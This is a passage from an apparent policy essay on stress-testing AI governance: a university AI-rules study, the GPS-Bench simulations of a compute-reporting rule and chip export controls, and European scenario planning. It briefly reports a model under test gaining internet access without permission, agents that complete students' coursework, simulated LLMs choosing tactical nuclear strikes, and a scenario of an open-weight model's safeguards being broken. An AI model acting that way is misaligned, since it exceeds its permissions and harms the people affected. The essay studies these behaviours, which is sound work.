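Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had included incident reporting in their draft Great American AI Act, which appeared the same week as OpenAI's blueprint. The wording of any federal law will matter a great deal if the law also overrides state laws. The June blueprint, if Congress adopted it as written, would probably cancel the monitoring rule that OpenAI asked California for in August.

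## University AI rules tested against increasingly autonomous AI

OpenAI's June blueprint would have required developers to report dangerous incidents, but it named no one to receive the reports. Biranchi Poudyal, a researcher at Charles Darwin University in Australia, looked for similar gaps in the rules of five universities. Far less is at stake in a university than in a treaty, but the procedure in *Stress-testing university AI governance* is unusually explicit because Poudyal wrote down what would count as a pass before judging any case.

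### Raising the AI's autonomy step by step

Poudyal collected 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia: Curtin, Edith Cowan, Murdoch, Notre Dame and the University of Western Australia (UWA). The documents covered assessment, privacy, research ethics, appeals and purchasing as well as AI, because an AI agent's actions can fall under several policies at once. Poudyal froze the documents, scenarios and scoring rules on 20 July 2026, the day before judging began.

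The 15 scenarios form five families: assessed work, representing a student, group work, research, and AI built into the university's own systems. Each has three levels. At the lowest, AI assists a person who stays in control. At the middle level, the person delegates a limited task and reviews the result. At the top, the AI has standing authority to act with little supervision. Poudyal defines the breakpoint as the level at which a university's rules first fail.

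The activity stays recognisable from one level of autonomy to the next, so the tester can usually attribute a failure to the added autonomy. It is harder to tell why a policy failed in a wind-tunnelling workshop, because the four worlds differ in many ways at once.

### The six questions and the pass mark

Poudyal tested 15 scenarios at each of five universities, for a total of 75 cases. For each case, Poudyal asked six questions about the documents and scored each answer from 0 to 3.

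| Question | What a score of 3 requires | What fails the case outright |
|---|---|---|
| Do the documents cover this actor, action and setting? | Explicit coverage of the scenario | A score of 0 |
| Does someone have the authority to decide? | A named decision-maker, criteria, a process and a route for review | A score of 0 or 1 |
| Are the rules compatible? | Rules that explicitly agree | A direct contradiction that no other rule settles |
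| Can the affected person follow a procedure? | Every step, with requirements and timing | A score of 0 |
| Do safeguards cover the main rights and risks? | Specific safeguards, oversight and a remedy | A score of 0 |
| Can the university detect change and revise its rules? | Regular and event-triggered reviews with a named owner | Nothing |

A case is "resolved" if the documents prescribe an answer and score 3 on coverage, authority, procedure and safeguards, and at least 2 on compatibility. It is "resolved through structured discretion" if they have a named person decide by stated criteria, through a procedure the student can use, and provide a way to challenge the decision. Almost everything else is "indeterminate". Poudyal never treated the documents' silence as permission or as a ban.

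Poudyal didn't average the scores, because a strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. Suppose a case scores 3 on five questions and 1 on authority. Its average is 2.67 out of 3, but the student still has nobody who can make a decision on known grounds, so the case fails.

### A student represented by AI

In the representation family, the lowest level is a student who privately uses AI to help with a lecture. Even this use may record the lecturer and other students. *Managing student use of AI assisted transcription and translation tools*, from the University of Melbourne, which wasn't in the study, addresses part of the problem. It treats AI transcription as a type of recording, which needs the express permission of the staff member in charge. The student therefore knows whom to ask for permission and what rule applies without it. To score 3 on authority, the university would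 also need criteria for granting permission and a way to challenge a refusal. None of the five universities in the study passed at the lowest level.

At the middle level, the student openly sends an AI to attend class in their place. The lecturer has to decide whether the student counts as present and whether the AI may keep what classmates said. Attendance and privacy rules are relevant, but they did not fully answer these questions at any of the five universities.

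At the top level, an AI conducts the student's appeal against a university decision. The University of Notre Dame Australia's *Student Appeals* (2026), in a version slightly later than the study, gives students ten working days to appeal against a decision of its discipline committee, names the committee that will hear the appeal, and lists the permitted grounds. It also preserves their right to seek help from an "external person or agency". An AI service might count as an agency, but the AI in this scenario does much more than help. A student who withdraws an appeal can't raise the matter again without significant new information, so if the AI withdrew one by mistake, someone would have to decide whether the withdrawal was binding.

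Universities also restrict what human helpers can do. A student at Edith Cowan can bring a friend, relative or member of the student guild to a hearing, but not a legal representative, according to the ECU Guild's *GAO Guide Appealing to the SAC* (2024). The Curtin Student Guild's *Special Guild Council Minutes 10 2025* (2025) record a request that support people in misconduct cases be allowed to advocate for the student. A university that hasn't settled how far a friend may speak for a student will struggle to decide what an AI may do. All 15 cases in this family were indeterminate.

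### Where the rules stopped working

The universities' rules resolved six of the 75 cases, resolved 14 through structured discretion and left 55 indeterminate. The table shows how many of the five universities had a usable answer to each scenario.

| Family | AI assists | AI takes on a delegated task | AI has standing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed work | Helps with a draft: 2 | Produces the assignment: 4 | Completes a semester's work: 0 |
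| Representing a student | Helps with a lecture: 0 | Attends class: 0 | Conducts an appeal: 0 |
| Group work | Assists the group: 4 | Acts as a delegate in the group: 0 | Collaborates autonomously: 0 |
| Research | Summarises the literature: 5 | Generates synthetic evidence: 0 | Conducts research: 0 |
| University systems | Remembers one course: 5 | Keeps a profile across courses: 0 | Acts across several systems: 0 |
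| **Total out of 25** | **16** | **4** | **0** |

University rules for assessed work sometimes cover more autonomous AI better than less autonomous AI. At least two universities had a complete answer for AI that produces a whole assignment but not for AI that helps with a draft, probably because rules on authorship clearly cover a finished assignment and are vaguer about help along the way. Poudyal (2026), in *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, found the same pattern in a September study of 20 Australian universities. When a student openly used AI to make an outline, the documents of 11 universities gave no supported answer. When the AI wrote a major first draft, only one university's documents did not settle the question. A tester who stops at the first failure can therefore miss that the rules work for a more autonomous AI.

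### A named role without criteria or a process

Poudyal found no case in which the documents named nobody. In 50 indeterminate cases, they named a role only in general terms, without enough criteria or process for a decision. The other five were near misses, in which the documents didn't fail outright but gave an incomplete answer.

Curtin University's *GenAI use at Curtin*, for example, tells students to ask their unit coordinator or lecturer how they may use AI in an assessment. If the coordinator hasn't decided, other Curtin guidance sets the default that students need written permission. RMIT University in Melbourne sent students to their course requirements without specifying what applied if those didn't cover AI. Neither university's binding rules mentioned generative AI in any of the September study's 15 scenarios. Yet Poudyal found that only one scenario lacked a supported answer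 at Curtin, compared with ten at RMIT.

Universities could fix many of these cases without a new AI policy by giving the named person criteria, a request form, a deadline and someone to review the decision. American universities seem to have a similar problem. Teleki, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Due Process Deficit* that procedures for understanding and contesting AI-related decisions had not kept pace with the universities' AI policies.

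### How much depends on one judgment

The published averages imply that every failure of safeguards, coverage and procedure occurred at the top level. Safeguards averaged 0.24 across the 25 cases at that level, a total of six points, so at least 19 cases scored zero. Poudyal recorded exactly 19 safeguard failures in the whole study, which means all of them were at the top level. The same calculation applies to coverage and procedure.

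At the two lower levels, all 25 outright failures came from the authority score alone. Each depended on a role named only in general terms scoring a 1 rather than a 2. If Poudyal had accepted a general role as sufficient, none of these cases would have failed outright, though some might still not have passed. At the top level, 20 of the 25 cases would have failed anyway. The finding that the rules can't handle AI with standing authority is therefore much more secure than the finding that they fail when a person delegates a task.

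A second coder would be most useful for checking that difference. Poudyal scored all 75 cases alone and does not claim that another person would have given the same scores. The September study used different categories, but it shows how much readers can disagree. An independent coder judged 75 of its 300 cases and agreed with Poudyal on 43, or 57%. After correcting for chance, agreement was about 0.4, where 1 is perfect. In ten of the 32 disagreements, Poudyal found no supported answer and the other coder found conditional permission. If a second coder were similarly lenient in the Western Australian study, some of the failures at the lower levels would disappear.

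Poudyal also wrote the scenarios and screened them for quality. Each needed at least 12 points out of 16, and every one Poudyal kept scored 15 or 16. The screening shows that the scenarios followed the study's own rules, but not that an outsider would find them plausible. Recent events support at least one of them. In February 2026 a company advertised an agent called Einstein that would log in to a student's account every day and submit the homework, though Futurism's *New AI Agent Logs Directly Into College Platform Canvas* couldn't establish whether it worked as claimed. The Indian Express' *AI agents are taking entire online courses for cheating students* later described American students using agents to watch lectures, take tests and chat with classmates. An AI that conducts a student's appeal remains more speculative.

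Poudyal acknowledges that the pass mark is strict enough to make failure likely. Staff might improvise a sensible answer where the documents have none. The test also measures how clear the documents' answers are, regardless of how good they are. A university that banned all AI, with clear procedures and a route for appeal, could do very well. In the September study, all 20 universities agreed on only one scenario, in which the assignment explicitly prohibited AI.

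### From documents to practice

A complete procedure can still fail in practice. The Curtin Student Guild's *Guild Council Minutes Special Meeting 01 2024* (2024) record that some students had been waiting since April for misconduct hearings, mostly about generative AI. Staff may also not know the rules. Times Higher Education cites a 2026 survey of nearly 2,000 American higher education workers, in which 46% were unaware of any policy on their use of AI at work.

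A real case would reveal delays and improvisation that the documents can't. A researcher could ask each university for permission to send an AI to a seminar, then record who replied, how long it took, what reasons they gave and whether anyone would review a refusal. Alistair Sackley, a policy officer at the University of Southampton, similarly proposes in *Pluralistic idealism alone won't govern future* that a student should be able to reach a human with authority and get an outcome before the consequences build up. The University of Tasmania is moving towards testing what happens in practice. UA.News' *University of Tasmania to strengthen AI assessment oversight* reports that outside auditors will review its assessments once or twice a year and consider possible scenarios of AI use.

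The documents change quickly. Murdoch University brought in a new appeals procedure a week after Poudyal froze the collection, and UWA (2026) updated its student guide to AI in August. Because Poudyal kept the scenarios and scoring rules fixed, someone could repeat the test on the new documents and see whether any breakpoint had moved.

### Applying the method to laws on frontier AI

Legislators could also change one variable at a time. For example, they could keep the attack on Hugging Face the same and vary only how widely the developer has released the model. If the model is on public sale, OpenAI's June blueprint requires a report. If a few partner companies are trying it out, the duty to report depends on the meaning of "deployed". If only the developer's own staff are running it, the duty apparently disappears. Drafters can then see that "deployed" is the word to change.

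Setting the pass criteria in advance would have helped in the argument over SB 1047. Chilson's prosecutor would probably lose in court but might still extract a settlement. A critic can call that settlement a failure of the bill, and a supporter can answer that the court would have applied the bill correctly. If they had agreed beforehand whether an unjustified settlement counted as a failure, they could have discussed how likely one was.

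Poudyal suggests that regulators give universities a small set of standard cases and make them cite the document, the authority and the fallback rule behind each answer. An AI regulator could do the same with developers' safety frameworks. One case might be a model under test that gains internet access without permission. OpenAI's staff faced the choice of whether to stop such a test on 27 June. The developer would have to name who makes that decision and the criteria for it.

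The six questions are less useful when someone is trying to get around the rule. Poudyal checked whether each question had an answer but did not examine what students, companies or AI agents would do next. The draft treaty to halt superintelligence might score well because it names decision-makers, sets out detailed procedures and includes a way to revise its limits, but inspectors could still miss a hidden group of fewer than 100 chips.

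A student who finds no rule on AI in a university's policy may be afraid to use it at all, whereas a company that finds no duty in a statute will usually conclude that it can go ahead. Anyone who finds a gap in a frontier AI law therefore has to work out who would exploit it and how much harm they could do.

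## A compute-reporting rule tested by language models

Poudyal's method doesn't show how people would react to a rule. RAND studies reactions by asking people to play officials. Language models can play the same parts much faster, and a tester can repeat the exercise hundreds of times. It is harder to confirm that a model playing a chipmaker behaves like a real chipmaker.

In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) collected 1,233 laws, regulations and other policy documents, had language models predict the effects of some of them, and compared the predictions with the historical record. One of their examples is a memo on a rule that would require domestic compute providers, the companies that rent out AI chips, to report large training runs.

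### Building actors from public records

To simulate an actor such as a regulator, Le and colleagues give a model a dated record of the actor's past behaviour, such as a legislator's votes or a company's lobbying disclosures and financial filings. The record stops before the policy under test. The simplest alternative, telling a model that it is a regulator and asking what it would do, invites a stereotype.

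The benchmark uses a fixed list of 34 roles, including state legislatures, regulators and start-ups. It scores three predictions for each policy: whether it will pass, which roles it will affect, and whether each affected role will gain or lose. People labelled 679 of the cases using cited evidence. Any training uses policies from before 2024, and the tests use later ones.

Le and colleagues also tested three arrangements of the models. In the first, a single model reads the whole policy and answers for every role at once. In the second, a separate agent plays each role without seeing the others. In the third, the agents exchange messages and can change their answers.

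### Five ways the reporting rule could fail

The system produced the memo as a first draft for experts to review. It draws on a list of seven ways rules commonly fail. Five of them matter for a reporting rule, but the memo covers only foreign free-riding.

The duty to report falls on whoever hosts the chips, so a developer can avoid it by renting chips abroad. The memo calls higher domestic penalties a weak fix because they only affect providers that already have to report. It recommends identity checks on customers, reciprocal reporting between countries, monitoring of chip supplies, or verified agreements with partner countries.

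The memo doesn't discuss why a developer would go abroad. Filing a report costs much less than moving a large training run, so most domestic developers would probably stay. The runs that fall outside the rule are more likely to belong to foreign developers or to someone with something to hide. A legislature could cover some of these runs by also requiring anyone who sells a model in the country to report how it was trained, wherever the training took place.

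Enforcement is weak if the agency can read a report but can't act on it. Le and colleagues make this point about incident reports, and would also let the agency pause a system or cut off its computing power. The same authority would suit a compute-reporting rule, but a developer that could lose a training run has a much stronger reason to train abroad than one that only has to file a report.

Their method does not account for this interaction. It rates a rule on six factors (relevance, coverage of the right actors, verification, enforcement, timeliness and containment), multiplies the ratings, and identifies the factor whose improvement would raise the total most if the others stayed the same. Suppose the reporting rule is rated 0.5 on coverage, 0.4 on enforcement and 1 on everything else, for a total of 0.2. Raising enforcement to 0.8 appears to double the total. But if the new power drives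 developers abroad and coverage falls to 0.2, the total drops to 0.16, lower than before the amendment.

Capabilities can leak even when every provider reports correctly. Le and colleagues cite an insider who took AI trade secrets from Google. The agency learns from a report that someone has trained a powerful model, but not who has a copy of the weights. The law would also need security standards for the weights of any reported model, as SB 1047 had, and a duty to report thefts.

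If the developer openly releases the weights, neither the reporting rule nor monitoring of the developer's own service covers copies of the model. Le and colleagues would therefore have developers stage the release or withhold high-risk weights. A reporting rule could require a second report, with safety test results, some weeks before any release.

Finally, the law may lag behind the technology. If a training run lasts two months and reports are due every quarter, the agency could learn about the run after it ends. Requiring a report before training starts would solve this. The agency also needs the power to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Developers can make a finished model more capable by giving it new tools, which may require hardly any extra training. For this reason, Le and colleagues recommend continuing to evaluate models after deployment, and a reporting rule could require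 an update when a model's abilities change substantially.

The benchmark doesn't score any of these diagnoses. The list of failures comes from an earlier version of the system, which Le and colleagues describe in an appendix and don't claim as a result of the paper. In a small check, they applied the list to 26 reported AI incidents without seeing labels they had derived from the facts of each incident. Their first choice of failure matched the label 46% of the time, compared with 38% for always picking the most common label. Their choice of weak link, which determines the repair, matched only 19% of the time. They think this is partly because the labels reflected what people did after an incident, while the method is meant to identify what would have prevented it.

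Official inquiries are a better standard. A model given only neutral facts about eleven failures, including Fukushima and the British Post Office scandal, identified the same failed link as the inquiry in eight of them. The researchers' labels matched the inquiry's finding in four of the eight cases they had coded. A legislator can use the memo as a list of questions, but it is poor evidence that coverage is the rule's worst weakness.

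### How often the predictions were right

The table shows the main results and one from an appendix on what actors do in public. All scores run from 0 to 1. The score for passage is the average of two accuracies, one on measures that passed and one on measures that failed, so random guessing gives 0.5. The others are F1 scores, which fall when a model misses a correct answer or adds a wrong one.

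| Prediction | Simple baseline | One model for all roles | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the measure pass? | 0.86, from the jurisdiction alone | 0.80, or 0.89 with earlier events | 0.96, but contaminated |
| Which roles will it affect? | About 0.25, by marking every role | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Will each role gain or lose? | 0.39, by always giving the commoner answer | 0.77 | 0.65, or 0.70 after three rounds of messages |
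| What will each actor do in public? | 0.12, by assuming everyone complies | Not tested | 0.25 |

Jurisdiction alone was a better predictor of whether a measure passed than a model given information about the measure's contents. The model did better than this baseline only when it was also given information about the events leading up to the measure. Models given only the titles of American bills scored between 0.51 and 0.55, barely better than guessing. Le and colleagues discount the 0.96 result as contaminated.

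The separate agents were only slightly better at finding the affected roles than a tester who marked all 34. About 14% of roles are affected, so marking every one would score about 0.25. The models were much better at judging who gains and who loses.

The models were worst at predicting what each actor would do, which is the prediction that matters most for a stress test. The best score was 0.25, although an actor's past record helped. Actors took no public action in about half of these test cases, yet the best-scoring model nearly always predicted that they would act. A tester who relied on it would expect far more lobbying and litigation than happens.

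A single model also beat the interacting agents. Le and colleagues explain that an agent that thinks only about itself can miss relative gains and losses, such as when a restriction on platforms benefits consumers. Agents also claimed too often that a policy affected them. Letting agents exchange messages recovered some of the lost accuracy in the main test. But in another test of up to twenty rounds, no form of discussion beat having no discussion. The agents sent 77% of their messages to others who already agreed with them. One round of discussion did help when each agent had private evidence.

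The agents' deals are harder to check. In a simulation of an American programme that gives researchers access to computing power, the agents playing Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed working with the other. In reality, Nvidia contributed $30 million and Microsoft $20 million, but they were among six firms that each made a separate commitment to the government, and the two had no bilateral deal.

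Fine-tuning on past policies improved a small open model. Its score for gains and losses rose from 0.60 to 0.67 with human labels, and to 0.72 when Le and colleagues added labels from another language model. It scored 0.62 at finding affected roles from a simpler list of twelve, compared with about 0.40 for much larger models without this training.

Le and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives the best predictions of who gains and loses, but their evidence is mixed. The fine-tuned small model scored 0.72, below the 0.77 a larger model scored without fine-tuning, though on a different set of cases. The small model scored 0.85 on another test, but a language model had written some of the answers counted as correct.

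Detailed descriptions of an actor's interests helped the models less reliably than examples of past behaviour. The descriptions improved two models' scores but lowered a third model's score from 0.61 to 0.45. Adding examples of past behaviour raised the third model's score to 0.72.

The models may also have reproduced some outcomes from their training data instead of predicting them. Le and colleagues chose a version of GPT-3.5 because its training data supposedly ended in September 2021, yet it answered four of six questions about outcomes from 2023 or later. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much newer model, answered all six. Even so, it scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5 on gains and losses in an earlier version of the benchmark (0.82 against 0.79). Le and colleagues can run a cleaner test after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, by scoring 68 predictions they recorded before the outcomes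 were known.

### The 2022 chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the US government barred exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them, and barred Americans from helping with either. Reactions to these restrictions can be used to check the imagined ones.

The rule affected companies and countries not named in its text. American chipmakers lobbied for different thresholds, and foundries and allied countries rearranged their supply chains. China responded with export controls, including restrictions in 2023 on gallium and germanium. According to Le and colleagues, those restrictions affected defence supplies and raised prices. Nvidia started selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, slower chips designed to stay within the American limits. In October 2023 the US government tightened the rule to cover them.

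Le and colleagues simulated thirteen actors in this dispute. Most of the positions are believable. American officials wanted to expand the controls, while chipmakers on both sides wanted looser thresholds. The agent playing China's government was content to keep the controls because they justified a drive for self-reliance. The argument is clever, but a tester who relied on that position could easily have missed China's retaliation.

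In one exchange, the agent playing the US executive first proposed lowering the thresholds to include the A800 and H800. The chipmakers' agent offered data on Chinese substitutes and asked for legal protection for compliant chips, and the executive agent agreed to adjust the thresholds instead of tightening them alone. Its first proposal was closer to what the government did a year later. But Nvidia announced both chips only after the original controls, so the model was using knowledge that officials in early October 2022 did not have. Limiting an agent's written record to earlier events doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

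The agents rarely changed position over ten rounds, doing so once in 370 opportunities with one model and 13 times in 390 with another. When the agents could also commit to joint projects, they formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. After Le and colleagues instructed every agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. Reciprocal reporting, one of the memo's fixes for the compute rule, could therefore look impossible or quite achievable depending on one instruction in the prompt.

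The A800 and H800 also suggest a weakness in the reporting rule that the memo doesn't mention. A developer could avoid reporting without going abroad by keeping a training run just below the threshold, or by splitting the work as the hypothetical criminals split their chip order. Legislators could count related runs together and let the agency ask about runs slightly below the threshold.

### Agents that agree too easily

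Many simulations have had weaker checks than GPS-Bench. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that used language models to simulate groups of people. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgement, such as whether the behaviour seemed believable, and some used another language model as the judge. Most studies drew their conclusions from a single run. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) argues that even experienced researchers struggle to say what a believability rating is evidence for.

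Earlier studies found that role-played opinions converge more than real ones, and recent work still finds too little variety. In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026), the sizes of the main effects closely matched those in human experiments (correlation 0.915), but the agents' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) describes agents that agreed with each other even though their stated preferences and low openness to persuasion predicted disagreement.

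This matters for a worst-case test because unusual actors often cause rules to fail. Suppose 99 compute providers out of 100 report honestly and one helps its customers hide their training runs. A simulation that reproduces the average provider would make the rule look sound. The tester has to add the dishonest provider deliberately, so the simulation can't show how likely such a provider is.

A simulation can also get the overall result right for the wrong reasons. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that groups of agents could produce outcomes similar to those of human groups without making decisions in the same way. A legislator relying on such a simulation might amend the rule to change an incentive that real companies don't respond to. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) limits this problem by letting language models make only strategic choices,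 such as how to regulate or allocate funding, while fixed rules govern the rest. In a test of the reporting rule, models could decide whether a developer trains abroad, and a simple formula could determine whether the agency receives a report.

### Agents that escalate

Governments simulated by language models have often been too aggressive. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reported that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Another 2024 study found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China.

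In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models, since replaced, in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full-scale nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents made its already extreme choices worse.

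The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but never chose any. If such models played the foreign governments in a test of the compute-reporting rule, negotiations over reciprocal reporting might fail simply because neither side would give way.

Deadlines also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the two effects. The tournament had no human players, so it doesn't show how people would have acted in the same crises. Someone testing a reporting rule could run the same negotiation with and without a deadline, then have former officials play a few of the rounds to see whether they concede where the models didn't.

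## European policy options tested across five futures, and how much the worst should count

A government considering a compute-reporting rule has to decide before it knows which future it will face. The reports may be pointless if AI progress stalls, or far too little if AI becomes dangerous. One response is to look for policies that would be worth having in every future, as the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, did for Europe in early 2026.

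### Forty options and five futures

The futures come from CFG's July 2025 study, *The future of AI*. They differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates or several compete.

In Plateau, progress slows as developers run out of good training data, and open-weight models spread. In Big AI, a few companies control the best systems. In Arms Race, the US and China compete over AI and treat safety as secondary. In Diplomacy, a serious incident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to negotiate limits. In Takeoff, AI systems do all AI research themselves and progress speeds up enormously.

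For *AI Preparedness*, seven CFG staff members independently judged over forty policy options, most of them from CFG's own or joint research. They scored each option from 1 to 3 on urgency, political feasibility and practical difficulty. They also picked their ten favourites, stated how confident they were in each option, and described how it would perform in each future and where it might backfire. CFG kept twenty options, including a unified European capital market, higher pay for AI experts in government, special zones where companies can build data centres faster, AI-based cyber defence and more safety research.

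CFG claims in its summary that all twenty options perform well in all five futures, but the criterion in its annex only requires an option to be valuable in several of them. The written verdicts fit this weaker criterion. For example, CFG considers new agencies for high-risk research critical in Arms Race but less so in Plateau. Robustness is the only one of the four main criteria without a numerical score, so readers can't tell how close the twentieth option was to the twenty-first.

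### A verification service in each future

One of the twenty options is a European service for checking that countries keep international AI agreements. Europe would develop chips that can prove their location and the type of work they are doing, methods for testing a model without revealing its design, and logs that show whether anyone has tampered with them. CFG compares this role to Vienna's as neutral ground for negotiations during the Cold War.

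The service fits best in Diplomacy, where the US and China have agreed to limits, each suspects the other of cheating, and European inspectors could check both. CFG argues that neither power could credibly verify the other's compliance. But in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and in Plan A, American and Chinese inspectors check each other's compliance directly. If the two governments prefer that arrangement, they might buy European equipment but not use European inspectors.

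CFG also calls the service essential in Arms Race, while acknowledging that it needs the consent of both the United States and China. In that future both powers press Europe to take sides, and if Europe joins American export controls, China has little reason to let Europeans into its data centres. "Essential" therefore means that Europe would badly need a working service, whether or not it could get one.

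In Takeoff, CFG expects records from the chips to show what AI systems are doing once people can no longer judge this for themselves. The equipment would have to be installed before then, and Harack and colleagues thought that methods for checking compliance at data centres would take five years of serious effort to develop. The equipment would also have to be in the data centres where the takeoff happens. These would probably be outside Europe, which CFG estimates hosts only about 5% of the world's AI computing power.

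The service has moderate value in Big AI, where it could help competition authorities. In Plateau there is little immediate demand for it. CFG would build it anyway so that Europe is ready if the plateau ends, but being ready is a benefit in one of the other futures. If the plateau lasts, the engineers could have done something more useful.

The service is clearly worth its cost in one future and might be in two more, depending on decisions in Washington and Beijing, so it could still be a good investment. But CFG mostly assesses how much Europe would need each option, and a stress test also has to assess whether the option would work.

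### A mild future with a bad ending

Each of CFG's futures has two endings, but the evaluators judged the options against the five futures, not the ten endings. This matters even in Plateau, because its two endings are so different. In "A bright winter", investors lose interest, progress slows and people have time to adapt. In "Decentralised mayhem", a fictional company, OmniAI, releases a capable open-weight model with new safeguards against harmful fine-tuning. By December 2027 a research collective has broken the safeguards. Criminals use uncensored copies to attack retailers, logistics networks and local governments, and nobody can recall the model.

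CFG recommends public funding for research into this kind of safeguard and considers it critical in Plateau, but that single verdict doesn't distinguish between the scenario's endings. The research makes little difference in the first ending. It could make a great deal of difference in the second, but only if it produces something better than OmniAI had, and CFG warns that fully protecting a model with public weights may be impossible.

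### What the filter leaves out

A measure can be vital in one of the five futures even if it is nearly useless in the other four. CFG acknowledges that its list may omit important measures that are highly specific to one scenario or face severe political obstacles.

The verification service is designed for bad futures, but it survived the filter because it does little harm in good ones. The filter is more likely to remove measures that would be expensive if the danger never came, such as a licence that developers need before they train a model, or a treaty that halts training. None of the twenty options would give a government a new power to stop a dangerous training run. Political difficulty alone didn't rule an option out, since three of the twenty have CFG's lowest score for feasibility.

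Those three create another problem, because the options depend on one another. CFG warns governments not to pick their favourites from the list for this reason. A joint European AI laboratory, for instance, needs the computing power that the special zones would provide. But the staff rated each option separately, and CFG concedes that its method doesn't capture these connections. The capital market reform scored low on feasibility, and if it fails, some of the other options may no longer be worth having.

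CFG could have kept such measures as contingency plans, as the British workshop does. It could have published a second list for Takeoff alone, stating the event that would justify using each measure.

### Three ways to choose

A government has to settle how much the worst future counts before it can decide whether to adopt a measure that helps in that future but leads to worse results in the others. Suppose it is choosing between no new rule, a duty to report large training runs, and a strict licence, and it scores each option in three futures. The scores are invented, and 100 is the best possible result.

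| Option | Plateau | Steady growth | Catastrophe | Worst score | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 50 | **88** |
| Reporting duty | 90 | 80 | 40 | 40 | **10** | 84 |
| Strict licence | 50 | 60 | 50 | **50** | 50 | 53.5 |

Under the maximin rule, the government compares the options only by their worst scores and picks the licence, whose worst score of 50 is the highest.

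Under minimax regret, the best option is the one whose largest regret across the futures is smallest. Regret is the gap between an option's score in a given future and the best score any option gets there. In the catastrophe, the best score is 50 and having no rule scores 0, a regret of 50. In the plateau, the best score is 100 and the licence scores 50, also a regret of 50. The reporting duty is never more than 10 points behind the best score, so it ranks first.

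The government finds an option's expected value by multiplying its score in each future by the probability of that future and adding the results. If it gives the three futures probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, having no rule has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.05 × 0 = 88, which is higher than 84 for the reporting duty and 53.5 for the licence.

Each method leads to a different choice from the same scores. Maximin is the hardest to defend as a general rule because it ignores probability. The licence scores 10 points higher than the reporting duty in a catastrophe and 40 points lower in a plateau, yet the licence would still be the maximin choice if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion. Expected value uses all the information in the table, but it needs a probability that nobody knows.

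The government can work out how much that probability matters. Suppose the probabilities of the first two futures stay in a ratio of 60 to 35. If there is no catastrophe, having no rule scores 92.6 on average and the reporting duty 86.3, about 6.3 points lower. If there is a catastrophe, the reporting duty scores 40 points higher than having no rule. The reporting duty therefore has the higher average score once the probability of catastrophe exceeds about 14%. The licence scores higher on average than the reporting duty only when that probability exceeds about 77%.

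### Changing the table changes the answer

All three methods depend on what the government puts in the table. Under maximin, the choice of futures matters most. Suppose the government adds a future in which an authoritarian rival takes the lead in AI. The licence makes this worse and scores 10, while the other two options score 30. The licence's worst score is now 10 and the reporting duty's is 30, so maximin favours reporting.

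Minimax regret depends on which options are in the table, including ones that nobody would choose. Suppose an official adds a complete ban on training, which scores 0 in the plateau, 0 in steady growth and 100 in the catastrophe. The ban has a maximum regret of 100, so the government rejects it. But the best score in the catastrophe is now 100, which raises the reporting duty's largest regret from 10 to 60. The licence's largest regret stays at 50, so the licence wins. This is a problem for a filter like CFG's, because removing the measures that help only in the worst future can change which of the remaining options looks best.

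Expected value depends on how bad the catastrophe is. A score of 0 puts the catastrophe only 80 points below ordinary growth, which seems far too small a gap if it means human extinction. If having no rule scored below −80 in a catastrophe, the reporting duty would have the higher expected value even with a 5% chance of catastrophe.

### Choosing without an agreed probability

In the early 2000s, researchers at RAND developed a method for problems like this called robust decision making. An analyst runs a proposed policy through hundreds or thousands of computer-generated futures and looks for the conditions under which it does badly. The analyst then revises the policy and works out how likely those conditions would have to be for a different policy to be better. Water agencies have used the method to plan for droughts.

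The 14% threshold is a small example of the same idea. The next table shows how it changes if people disagree about what the reporting duty would do.

| Cost of reporting in a plateau | Gains 20 points in a catastrophe | Gains 40 points | Gains 80 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 14% | 7% | 4% |
| 10 points | 24% | 14% | 7% |
| 20 points | 39% | 24% | 14% |

An official who puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% should support the reporting duty in every cell. One who puts it at 25% disagrees a great deal with the first about AI, but should also support the duty in every cell except the bottom left. An official who puts it at 5% should support the duty only if it is both cheap and very effective.

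Robust decision making is harder to use for AI policy than for water management. An engineer can check a model of a river against decades of measurements. No comparable model exists for AI laws, and in the tests by Le and colleagues, language models were poor at predicting what companies and officials would do in public. If a government used the method for an AI rule, people would probably argue about the model instead of about probabilities. The government would also still have to decide how bad a result it should be willing to accept.

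### Precaution and its critics

Maximin resembles the precautionary principle, the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) distinguish two versions of the principle. The strict version prohibits anything that might endanger the public until its supporters prove that it is safe, which would block the most powerful AI for the foreseeable future. The EU's version weighs the downsides of regulating against the downsides of not regulating, which makes it much closer to expected value.

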